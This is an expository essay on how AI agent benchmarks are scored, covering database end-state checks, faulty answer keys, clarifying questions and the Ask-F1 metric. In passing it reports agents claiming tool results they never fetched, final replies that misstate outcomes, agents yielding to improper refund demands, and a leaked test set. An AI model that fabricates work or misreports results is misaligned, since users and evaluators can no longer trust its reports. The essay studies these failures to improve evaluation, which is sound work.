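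The original τ-bench, from 2024, scores agents by comparing databases. A program carries out the reference actions on a fresh copy of the data, and the agent passes if its own copy ends up the same. In some tasks, the agent's replies must also contain certain strings, such as the amounts a customer asked about.

An agent can pass this check without understanding the task. If the right response is to refuse a refund, the expected database is identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) is therefore too generous in describing the check as capturing both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), a do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, so an airline score of 50% is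 only 12 points better than doing nothing. An agent that replied with all the data passed 9.6% of the retail tasks and 40% of the airline tasks, because its reply was bound to contain some of the required strings.

There is still a good case for judging changes more strictly than look-ups. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of calls of each type in a run with the number in a successful run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change multiplied the odds of success by 0.04, and each extra or missing look-up by 0.81. For GPT-5 on the retail tasks, the figures were 0.35 and 0.99.

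Part of that result follows from the scoring, because only changes can alter the database. The counts also ignore what the agent changed. An agent that returns the white shirt instead of the blue one has still made one change, so the run doesn't deviate by this measure.

τ²-bench came out on June 10, 2025, and τ³-bench on March 18, 2026, according to Barres, lead author of τ²-bench. τ²-bench added telecom tasks in which the user also has tools. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues built τ-bench, added voice conversations and banking tasks in τ³-bench. The banking tasks depend on 698 internal documents. An agent may have to freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, and it passes if the database shows the correct updates.

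*UI-TAU Bench*, a descendant from another group, appears in *When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026). Its agents build a small on-screen form to collect details missing from the request, and a session passes only if the resulting database exactly matches the reference. During training, the researchers also had a language model grade the forms, but it could give high marks to forms that couldn't submit the values the user wanted, so they used the database results to correct its grading.

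The table gives recent scores. The scores for Kolibri-1, an Aleph Alpha model, come from LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, and the dates in those rows show when the site recorded them.

| Test | Agent | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Kolibri-1 | 94.7% | October 3, 2026 |
| τ²-bench airline | Kolibri-1 | 76.7% | October 3, 2026 |
| τ²-bench retail | Kolibri-1 | 69.9% | October 3, 2026 |
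| τ³-bench banking | Kolibri-1 | 38.1% | October 3, 2026 |
| τ³-bench banking | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | about 25% | March 2026 |
| UI-TAU Bench, 300 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 46.67%, best of three tries | October 2026 |

GPT-5.2 scored only 40% on the banking tasks even when it was given the exact documents it needed, so trouble finding documents can't explain all of its failures.

### Changes nobody asked for

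An agent can return the blue shirt and also overwrite the customer's home address. To catch this, the evaluator saves the database before the run and compares it with the database afterwards. Let *D* be the set of changes the agent made, *R* the changes the task requires and *A* all the changes it allows, including the required ones. The agent passes if

$$R \subseteq D \subseteq A$$

Anything in *R* but not in *D* is missing, and anything in *D* but not in *A* is unwanted. In the wrong-shirt run, the agent marked the white shirt "return requested" instead of the blue one, so the blue shirt's change is missing and the white shirt's is unwanted.

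τ-bench's comparison is the special case where *A* equals *R*. It does fail an agent for overwriting the address, but with the same zero that it gives an agent that never started. AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, has separate tests for the required changes and for collateral damage. For the shirt, one test would look for the return, another would check the refund card, and a third would confirm that every other order, address and card is as it was. The evaluator has to decide which by-products are harmless, such as an entry in the search history. If that list is too short, good runs fail.

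Comparing snapshots misses actions that don't affect the final data, so the evaluator needs the log of calls to catch them. For example, an agent might return the white shirt, cancel that return and then return the blue one. The final database would be correct, but the customer would have received three confusing emails. Reading a file doesn't change the data either, so AM-Bench, which scores completion and compliance separately, has to check which protected files an agent opened.

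A pass rate also treats all failures alike. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, contrast a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed in all five runs of a task. But on 13 tasks where the simulated customer pushed for something the policy forbade, GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

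### What the agent tells the user

After returning the white shirt, the agent could write any of these:

- "I've returned the white shirt, and the refund will go to your Visa card."
- "Your shirt is on its way back."
- "I've returned the blue shirt."

The first reply is true, and the customer can spot the mistake and fix it. The second contains no false statement but leaves out the choice the agent made, so a check that only looks for false claims would pass it. The third is false. To score a reply, the evaluator can list the facts the user needs (here the item, the refund card and whether the return went through) and compare what the agent says about each with the final state. A missing fact should count against the reply, though less than a false one.

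τ-bench's required strings are a weak version of this. They confirm that a number appears somewhere in the agent's messages, but not that the agent said something true with it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* points to a task whose required string is "4", which an agent could produce by mentioning a flight at 14:00.

Agents can also report work they never did. Soni left two models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main ranking because they made no clean tool calls on the tasks that needed one. Several of their answers still began with "Per" and a tool's name, then gave plausible values. For mistral-7b, the software that reads the model's output may have lost some real calls. Only the log can show whether an agent called the tool, because the answer looks the same to a user whether it did or not.

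Evaluations should score the agent's reply separately from the final state. An agent that returns the wrong shirt fails the task even if it admits the mistake, but the customer is much better off than if the agent had reported success.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these scores depend on the answer key. The key for one τ-bench retail task includes exchanging an item for the same item, although the shop's rules require a different option. The key for an airline task includes giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows this only if the customer wants to change or cancel the flight, and this customer didn't. An agent that followed the policy in either task would fail.

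Other keys accepted only one of several good outcomes. One key accepted a booking with no checked bags but rejected the same booking with three free ones. Cuadron and colleagues count both as correct. That seems reasonable if the customer doesn't care, but someone travelling light might see the three bags as a change they didn't ask for, so the task should state what the customer wants.

Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited agents to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also judged the users' instructions too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, some simulated users were told to pay with "the credit card" when they had two on file, and the key accepted only one. The researchers corrected the keys, filled out the instructions and ran three models on the original and revised tasks. The table gives average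 success over three runs, in percent.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. The original gap between first and last was only six points, or three tasks out of 50, so that ranking was not very reliable. The corrected tasks also give the simulated user more information to share, so some of the improvement comes from that rather than from better scoring.

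Princeton University's agent leaderboard, HAL, dropped the faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set keeps 26 of the 50. The 24 it excludes had one or more of these problems:

- The key was wrong, for example because a value had the wrong type or a passenger's details were incorrect.
- The key broke the airline's policy, by cancelling a flight that the agent may not cancel or issuing a certificate without the required conditions.
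- The description was ambiguous or left out something the agent needed.
- The task referred to dates in the past, which made the request impossible.

As of December 2026, the best accuracy on the cleaned set is 83.1%, while Princeton HAL lists 58.8% as the best on all 50.

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the test's 50 tasks: the answer key conflicted with the policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the database or grading had errors in eight. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that 13 agents passed five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10.0 of the remaining 25, so the average agent reliably passed almost none of the faulty ones.

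Kirgis and colleagues' search method explains some of that. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where the more capable agents did worse. Two language models then read each log alongside the answer key, without knowing the result, and decided whether the run should have passed. The researchers also checked each task by hand. This method is good for finding keys that reject correct work, but it is much less likely to find keys that accept bad work, because tasks with those keys have high pass rates and don't appear faulty.

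Agents sometimes get passes they haven't earned. Princeton HAL withdrew results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard after it emerged that one agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Evaluators can find other unearned passes by running an agent that does nothing, and by reading a sample of the successful runs as closely as the failed ones.

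## Separating misunderstanding from failed execution

When an agent returns the wrong shirt, the end-state check can't show whether it misunderstood the customer or copied the wrong item number. The fix depends on the cause, since a misunderstanding calls for a question or a look-up and a copying error calls for more care with the tool call. An evaluator can tell them apart by changing what the agent knows and repeating the task, or by following each of the user's requirements through the transcript to the final state.

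### Changing what the agent knows

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the first method on 500 software problems. A language model shortened the description of each problem. Agents then worked from the full description, from the short one alone, or from the short one with a simulated user who had the full text. All six models did best with the full description and worst with the short one alone. With a user to question, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-description success rate, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. To get these results, the researchers had to require the agents to ask questions, because they rarely asked any by default.

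Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, published in July, applied the same design to everyday errands. They took tasks from AppWorld, with its nine simulated apps, and changed each by hand so that the agent has to talk to the user. The result is 516 tasks. There are 102 of each of the following kinds, and another 210 that combine two or three kinds:

- Underspecified: the user wants a workout note attached to an email, and there are two workout notes.
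- Infeasible: the user wants an announcement forwarded to an address that doesn't exist.
- Approval-requiring: the user wants to buy some things for a brother, and wants the agent to check back if the money he sent doesn't match the total price. It doesn't match.

The simulated user has a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches one on the list, the user gives the listed answer. Otherwise it gives a reply such as "Decide it yourself". The model playing the user must output which entry it used, so a program can record which of the necessary questions the agent asked. Chen and colleagues read 312 of the replies and found that four were wrong. When they changed the model playing the user, GPT-5.5's score stayed between 39.2% and 44.5%.

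That score is stricter than ordinary task completion, which is the share of tasks whose final state passes every test. The stricter score also requires the agent to have asked every necessary question, but it doesn't penalize needless ones, a debatable choice. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 48.6%.

### What each difference measures

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in three settings to find out how much of the difficulty came from missing information. In the withheld setting, the user refuses to give any of it. In the normal setting, the agent can get it by asking. In the full-information setting, the agent has all of it from the start. The table gives percentages of tasks.

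| Kind of task | Withheld | Normal (stricter measure) | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 24.5 | 38.2 | 83.3 |
| Infeasible | 8.8 | 61.8 | 80.4 |
| Approval-requiring | 22.6 | 58.8 | 76.5 |
| Combined | 4.3 | 25.7 | 75.2 |
| All 516 | 12.8 | 41.8 | 78.1 |

The agent scored 65.3 points higher with full information than with information withheld, and this difference shows how much the user's answers improved its score. The comparison is sound because both settings use the ordinary measure.

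GPT-5.5 still failed 21.9% of the tasks when it had all the answers. Missing information can't explain those failures, but they aren't all failures of execution either, since an agent can misread what it has been told. Some also result from the test itself. GPT-5.5 completed 85.3% of the original AppWorld tasks, compared with 78.1% of the modified ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to extra steps that their changes introduced and to the awkward format, in which the agent has to combine the request with a separate list of answers.

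The 36.3-point gap between the normal and full-information settings is an upper limit on how much having to ask lowers ordinary completion, because an agent that guesses the right workout note without asking fails the stricter measure even though its final state is correct. The actual drop may be close to that limit, since Chen and colleagues report that agents had asked all the necessary questions in the runs that succeeded.

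Each underspecified or infeasible task has exactly one necessary question, so failures on these tasks can be split further. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| GPT-5.5, normal setting | Underspecified | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 102 |
| Asked the necessary question | 52 | 82 |
| Asked it and completed the task | 39 | 63 |
| Asked it and still failed | 13 | 19 |
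| Never asked it | 50 | 20 |

Once GPT-5.5 had asked, it completed about three quarters of both the underspecified and the infeasible tasks. Its much lower score on underspecified tasks therefore comes almost entirely from not asking. Perhaps infeasible tasks are easier to notice, because forwarding an email to a nonexistent address produces an error, while both workout notes open normally.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the withheld setting that agents can't solve the tasks by reasoning about the apps alone, but GPT-5.5 still passed about a quarter of the underspecified ones. An agent that has to choose between two notes will guess right half the time. An agent may also remember the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder filled in missing details from its own knowledge, which probably raised its score on the shortened descriptions.

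Giving the agent full information is also less useful for testing whether it asks for approval. If the agent knows from the start that the user will approve a purchase, evaluators can't tell whether it would otherwise have asked permission.

Evaluators can also read too much into a large improvement. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), complete task descriptions raised three models' productivity scores on software problems by factors of 2.3 to 10.6. The paper concludes that the main bottleneck is missing information, not the ability to do the work. But the largest gain took GPT-5-mini from 0.031 to only 0.329, and no model scored above 0.387, so something else also limited the agents.

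### Reading a single pair of runs

The averages don't say why an agent failed a particular task. For that, the evaluator has to compare the original run with a full-information run of the same task:

| Original run | Full-information run | What the pair suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The added information changed the outcome |
| Fail | Fail | Nothing definite: the agent may have acted badly or misread the request, or the task may be faulty |
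| Pass | Pass | The agent didn't need the information, or it guessed well |
| Pass | Fail | Chance, or the extra text got in the way |

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) describes similar limits of a related test that gives phone agents a list of sub-goals. If an agent fails without the list and passes with it, that shows only that this particular list changed the outcome. If it fails both times, the list may have been wrong. Chance also affects single runs, so the evaluator should repeat the task both with and without the list before drawing conclusions about it.

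An agent can pass a task without having understood the request. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that watch video from a wearer's point of view and act on simulated websites. In 28 of the tasks, the wearer's request could refer to several objects in view, and one question would have settled which. Four models passed 78 of 112 runs on these tasks. The researchers then checked what each agent knew when it made its choice. In 69 of the 78 passes, that information still fit at least two objects that would have required different choices on the website. The agent had received an answer to a question before choosing in only three of the 78 passes.

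A run with full information wouldn't identify the agents that guessed, because they would pass it too. To find them, the evaluator has to look at what the agent did when it made the choice, or add a paired task, as in the example of the blue and white shirts.

### Five errors around a question

Chen and colleagues describe five ways in which agents failed on *AppWorld-UL*. The shirt examples are added here.

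| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Doesn't notice the problem | Returns the first shirt in the list as if there were only one |
| Notices it, then invents an answer | Sees two shirts and decides that the customer must mean the white one |
| Asks a bad question | "There's an issue with your order. How should I proceed?" |
| Forgets earlier requirements | Learns that it's the blue shirt, then refunds the wrong card |
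| Mixes up the answers | Asks about the shirt and the card together, then applies a reply to the wrong question |

In the first three cases, the agent acts without information that it could have had, so a full-information run should fix them. In the last two, the user has already given the answer and the agent loses or misapplies it, so supplying the same answer at the start may not help. Chen and colleagues don't count how often each error occurred. But in 50 of GPT-5.5's 63 failures on the single-question tasks, it never asked the necessary question, which suggests that the first three cases account for most failures when a request is underspecified.

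### Following each requirement through the transcript

Repeating a run takes time and money, and evaluators can't repeat a past conversation with a real customer. They can instead use the transcript to label what went wrong. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) distinguishes causes mainly by whether the agent had access to the necessary information. If the information appears nowhere in the user's messages, the context or the tool results, the cause is "Underspecified User Intent". If the information was there and the agent still pursued the wrong goal, the cause is "Intent-Plan Misalignment".

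Those labels can be hard to apply. *AgentRx* (2026) includes a τ-bench run that received both. The task didn't say which of several black lamps the customer wanted, so the first label fits. The agent also changed the order too early, which locked the order before the customer could swap a backpack. That mistake received the "Intent-Plan Misalignment" label, though it looks more like bad timing than a misread goal.

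In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026), a judge records whether the user raised each requirement of a task, whether the agent engaged with it, and whether the final result met it. A requirement counts as raised if the user stated it, clearly implied it, or confirmed it when asked. It counts as engaged with if the agent pursued, addressed or asked about it, correctly or not.

The test has 74 web tasks. In 38, the agent finds information on live websites. In the other 36, it acts on copies of real sites, for example by ordering food or sending an offer to a freelancer. Each task is given once in its original wording and once by each of four simulated personas: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. There are 44 personas across 11 subject areas. A language model receives the persona's profile and the original instruction, writes the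 request as that person would, and answers the agent's questions. The agent sees only the conversation.

Li and colleagues ran nine models on all 370 combinations of task and requester. Completion, the average share of requirements met, fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the personas. It was 0.504 for experts and 0.402 for older adults. The researchers then took the 1,230 cases in which a model scored lower for a persona than for the original request, and gave each one a main cause:

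| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent engaged with what the user raised but still missed a requirement | 59.9% |
| The agent missed only requirements that the user never raised | 17.1% |
| The agent stopped before the final step because the user had asked it to | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step on its own | 9.7% |
| The agent never engaged with a requirement that the user raised | 2.1% |

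The 59.9% may include misunderstandings as well as failures of execution. Suppose a customer asks to return "the shirt with the torn sleeve", and a message in the account shows that this is the blue one. One agent looks for the torn shirt and wrongly decides that it's white. Another identifies the blue shirt but enters the white shirt's number. In both runs the user raised the requirement, the agent engaged with it, and the result didn't meet it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these labels can't separate a misreading from a failed action, so their conclusion that the bottleneck is "carrying what the user said through a long sequence of actions" goes beyond the evidence.

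A fourth label would help, recording which target the agent said it had chosen before it acted. If the agent wrote that it would return the white shirt, it had probably misunderstood, but if it named the blue shirt and then returned the white one, the tool call was at fault. This works only when the agent states its choice, and it still leaves some cases unclear. In *EgoUseBench*, the websites' search results contain many similar products, and when agents were given the goal in text, 90.2% of the analysed failures came from not matching the description to a suitable item. The agents could have misread the description or searched carelessly.

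The causes also differ by type of task. Of the 1,230 cases, 887 came from information tasks, and agents missed a raised requirement in 76.7% of those. The other 343 came from action tasks, where agents missed a raised requirement in 24.2% of cases and never took the final step in 74.9%. The pooled 59.9% may therefore mislead an evaluator interested in agents that buy and send things. That percentage also counts cases rather than points, so missing one small requirement weighs as much as failing completely.

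The labels for "engaged" and "raised" are less reliable than the label for whether the result met a requirement. Two people labelled the same requirements as the judge, GPT-5.6-terra, for 22 of the tasks. On whether the result met a requirement, they agreed with the judge 86% and 88% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (κ) of 0.72 and 0.75. For "engaged", they agreed 97% and 96% of the time, but κ was only 0.55 and 0.30 because the judge marked nearly every requirement as engaged. For "raised", κ was 0.47 and 0.20. The split between the 59.9% and the 17.1% depends on "engaged" and "raised", and nobody checked the final causes by hand.

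### When the user wants something else

A persona's request may differ from the original task, but the agent is still scored against the original. In one case, an expert asked for a draft reply. The agent wrote the draft without sending it, as the user wanted, but failed the task. In another, an older adult asked for a nearby gym, although the original instruction named three particular businesses. The agent found a different gym, which satisfied the user and met none of the requirements.

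So the fall from 0.689 to 0.441 doesn't measure misunderstanding alone. In 28.3% of the cases that lost points, the agent either stopped where the user had asked it to or missed a requirement that the user never raised. A good question might have brought out a requirement the user had forgotten, but no question would have helped if the persona had changed the goal. The cleanest fix is to write a new end-state check for each persona's request. For the expert, the check would require a draft and fail an agent that sent it.

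The simulated people can also give bad answers. When agents asked questions, 78% of the personas' replies added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one task an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas said 2025 or 2026, but the copied site held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original wording, the agent didn't ask and passed. *AppWorld-UL* largely avoids this problem because its user can give only prepared answers, though that makes the conversations less varied.

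### Showing the profile and forcing a question

Li and colleagues tried two ways to recover the lost points, both with GPT-6 Astra and the same opening requests. First they showed the agent the persona's profile. Completion fell by 0.027 on information tasks (95% confidence interval −0.051 to −0.001) and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the second interval, −0.007 to 0.069, includes zero. The agent did use the profile, writing longer answers for experts, whose satisfaction rose by 0.34 points out of 5, and shorter ones for older adults, whose completion fell by 0.070.

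In the second rerun, the agent had to ask at least one question before acting. Completion on the personas' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that chance could easily explain. On action tasks with the original wording, which already contained everything the agent needed, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of those runs went from pass to fail, and one went from fail to pass. In all five new failures, the simulated user answered with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, and the agent followed that condition.

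Neither rerun gave the agent full information. A profile describes a person's age, income and habits, so it gives the agent little help in choosing which businesses to look up. A compulsory question helps only if it's the right one, and in the main experiment just 24% of the agents' 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. More than half were about something the user had already said. So these results don't contradict *AppWorld-UL*, where GPT-5.5 improved greatly once it had the missing answers. A comparable test would keep each persona's wording and add the requirements missing from it. If completion returned to about 0.689, missing information would explain the loss, and if it stayed near 0.441, the agents would be mishandling what they had been told.

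### Satisfied users and completed tasks

After each run, the persona rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether it thought the agent had done the job. Satisfaction averaged between 3.10 and 3.59 in the four groups of personas, compared with 4.04 for the original requests. The same model rated the original requests, but without a profile.

Completing the task didn't guarantee a good rating. When an agent met every requirement of the original task, personas gave it a 5 in 62.7% of cases, compared with 84.1% for the original wording. They gave it a 3 or lower in 25.9% of cases, compared with 9.5%. Some of these users had probably asked for something the original requirements didn't cover.

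Personas also approved of failures. In 800 failed action runs, they thought the job was done 56% of the time after reading the agent's reply, but only 27% of the time after seeing what had changed on the site. Some had been misled, since the agent's final reply didn't match the outcome in 26% of the action cases that lost points. Others were right to be content, because they had asked the agent to stop. In those 138 cases, the average rating fell from 3.69 to 1.86 after the persona saw that nothing had changed.

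The second rating is hard to trust. The persona still had the original instruction to finish the job, so it marked the agent down for obeying the persona's own request to stop. Li and colleagues treat the first rating as the better measure of whether the agent served the user, but that rating rewards misleading replies. Excluding the requested stops, cases where the action failed averaged 3.47 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when it told the truth.

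The ratings were also unstable. In one hiring task, an older-adult persona wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer. Two models prepared the offer and stopped, but the persona rated one 5 and the other 2. Two human raters who scored 22 of the tasks matched the persona's first rating exactly only about 37% of the time, though they came within a point of it nearly 80% of the time. Small differences in satisfaction between models or groups of users are therefore weak evidence, and weaker still if the personas don't closely resemble real people.

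## Scoring the questions an agent asks

To score an agent's questions, an evaluator needs a list of the gaps in the request and a way to decide whether a question is about one of them. Gap recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that were about a gap.

Suppose the customer hasn't said which shirt to return or which card to refund. The agent asks which shirt, what was wrong with it, and whether the customer wants a receipt. Only the first question is about one of these two gaps, so the agent's precision is 33% (one of three questions) and its recall is 50% (one of two gaps).

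Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the two in a score they call Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The shirt agent's Ask-F1 is 40%. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. In Trinh and colleagues' example, a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas an ordinary average would be 44%.

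If each useful question settles a different gap, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2h}{n + k}$$

where *h* is the number of gaps found, *n* the number of questions and *k* the number of gaps. One more question then raises the expected score only if its chance of finding a new gap is more than half the current score. An agent at 60% should keep quiet unless that chance is above 30%. This threshold is the same whether the answer decides the colour of a chart or which customer records the agent deletes.

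Ask-F1 also can't score tasks with no gaps, because recall is then undefined. For those, the evaluator can simply count the questions.

An earlier benchmark, NoisyToolBench, separately measured whether agents asked the expected question and how many irrelevant or repeated questions they added. For *Learning to Ask*, the paper that introduced it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 tools. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked key information, 17.3% contained errors, 15.3% called for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3% could refer to several things. The researchers then built 200 tasks with these faults to test agents.

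They also tried a prompt that told the agent to check for missing or wrong details before every tool call. When key information was missing, GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of tasks without the prompt and 90% with it. But its rate of correct final answers rose only from 34% to 36%. An agent can ask the right question and still fail to use the answer well, so scoring its questions can't replace checking the result.

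### Gaps that appear only after work begins

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues published in April 2026, has 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. The tasks have 1,131 gaps in total, and most have three to five each. About 42% of the gaps are missing values. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Another 36% are ambiguous wordings, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

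The agent can ask a simulated user questions. The simulated user answers if the question asks about missing information and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking questions and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

An agent can discover many gaps only by inspecting the code or the database. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore and 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

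The table gives percentages. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs passes.

| Tasks | Model | Success, full information | Success, had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
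| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Coding | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on the database tasks. Part of that fall comes from the scoring. An agent has to fill every gap to pass, so one that asks about most gaps can still fail most tasks. If a task has four gaps and the agent has an independent 61.2% chance of asking about each, it asks about all four in 14% of runs. Its chance of doing so at least once in three runs is 36%, close to the observed success rate.

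The two GPT models asked fairly precise questions, but only between one and two per task. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success but the lowest Ask-F1, because almost three quarters of its questions didn't address the gaps. Ranking the agents by success alone would therefore give a different order from ranking them by Ask-F1 alone.

Newer models do much better. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.67%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.33% and Grok 4.7 76.00%, each with a margin of error of more than four points. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.32%. These figures appear to be success rates over three runs, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex have almost the same values there as in the paper. But Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33% in the ranking and 24% in the paper, so scores from the two sources shouldn't be mixed.

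Needless questions don't lower the new success rates, so we can't tell from those rates alone whether the agents ask good questions or just ask a lot of them. We would also need each model's precision. To measure how much success the newer agents still lose by having to ask, we would need full-information runs.

### Whether extra questions should count against an agent

Trinh and colleagues penalise extra questions because using an agent that asks 50 questions is slower than doing the job by hand. Chen and colleagues leave precision out of AppWorld-UL's main score because a task can have several valid solutions and nobody can list every reasonable question in advance.

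If the score leaves out precision, an agent can do well by asking about everything, which burdens the user. Including precision, however, penalizes sensible questions that the test's author didn't think of. For example, an agent might ask whether the customer would rather exchange the shirt than return it. Many customers would welcome that question, but it lowers the agent's precision if it isn't on the list of gaps.

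The choice between recall and Ask-F1 can change which agent scores higher. On AppWorld-UL, Claude Opus 4.7 had 69.4% recall and 59.9% precision, while Kimi K2.6 had 67.7% recall and 68.8% precision. Kimi K2.6 would therefore have the higher Ask-F1, at about 68% to 64%. But it succeeded on only 28.4% of the underspecified tasks, compared with 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Precision was 80% to 91% on tasks that agents completed and 40% to 47% on tasks they failed. This doesn't prove that extra questions cause failures, since an agent that is already failing may ask more of them.

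Penalising extra questions is easier to justify in HiL-Bench than in most tests, because each gap was checked to make sure that it matters and has one definite answer. But the matching rules are strict. The judge rejects broad questions, and it gives a question that covers several gaps credit for only one. An agent that asks "Which shirt, and which card should I refund?" would get one answer and have to ask again, although a customer would probably prefer a single message. The judge also rejects about 9% of valid questions, which lowers the agent's precision and withholds an answer it needs. However, the published formula doesn't penalise repetition. If an agent asks about the same gap ten times, all ten questions count as relevant.

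As a compromise, an evaluator can penalise only clearly needless questions. These include repeated questions, questions whose answer is in the request or the records, and questions the user has ruled out. AppWorld-UL already lists the questions the user has ruled out for a task. In one task, the user wants a coffee maker within a price limit, and two suitable ones are available. If the agent asks for approval anyway, the user replies that it didn't have to. The evaluator can report recall next to the number of needless questions per task, and leave reasonable extra questions out of both.

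### Asking too late, or once too often

Neither recall nor precision depends on when the agent asks. An agent that returns the white shirt and then writes "Was that the right one?" has found the gap too late. The evaluator should therefore count a question only if it comes before the first change that depends on the answer.

An agent also has to know when to stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,120 short conversations. At each turn, the right next step is either to ask or to answer. A model under-clarifies if it answers too soon and over-clarifies if it asks when it should answer. After the first question, the simulated user gives a precise reply, refuses to reply, or says something vague, off-topic, contradictory or false. The model should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any other reply.

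Qwen-2.5-7B mostly answered without asking again, which was the right choice after 96.6% of precise replies but only 36.5% of vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly asked again, and its figures were 36.8% and 94.8%. Averaging over the six kinds of reply can exaggerate how well a model judges when to ask, because a model that always asked again would be right for four of the six and average about 67%. That is more than the 64.2% of OpenAI's o3, and it makes the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 74.8% and Qwen-2.5-7B's 57.9% hard to interpret. Evaluators should therefore report separately how often a model answers when it should ask and how often it asks when it should answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, made the right choice after only 14.5% of refusals, because it kept asking users who had already declined to say more.

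### What a question is worth

Counting gaps treats every gap as equally important. Decision theory offers a way to include the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's best guess is right, *L* the loss if it's wrong, and *c* the cost to the user of answering a question. If the agent acts now, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. A question that always gets a correct answer removes this loss, so (1 − *p*)*L* is the expected value of perfect information. The agent should ask when

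$$(1 - p)\,L > c$$

Suppose that returning the wrong shirt costs the customer $10 in time and postage, and that reading and answering a question costs $1. If the two shirts are equally likely, acting without asking has an expected loss of $5, so the agent should ask. If the customer has already complained about a torn sleeve on the blue shirt, the agent may be 95% sure. The expected loss is then 50 cents, so the agent should return the blue shirt without asking.

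Now suppose the return is irreversible because the shop resells returned clothes immediately. Whichever shirt the customer wants to keep is discontinued and worth $100 to them. If the agent guesses wrong, the customer loses that shirt permanently.

| Chance that the guess is right | Loss if wrong | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | $5.00 | $1 | Ask |
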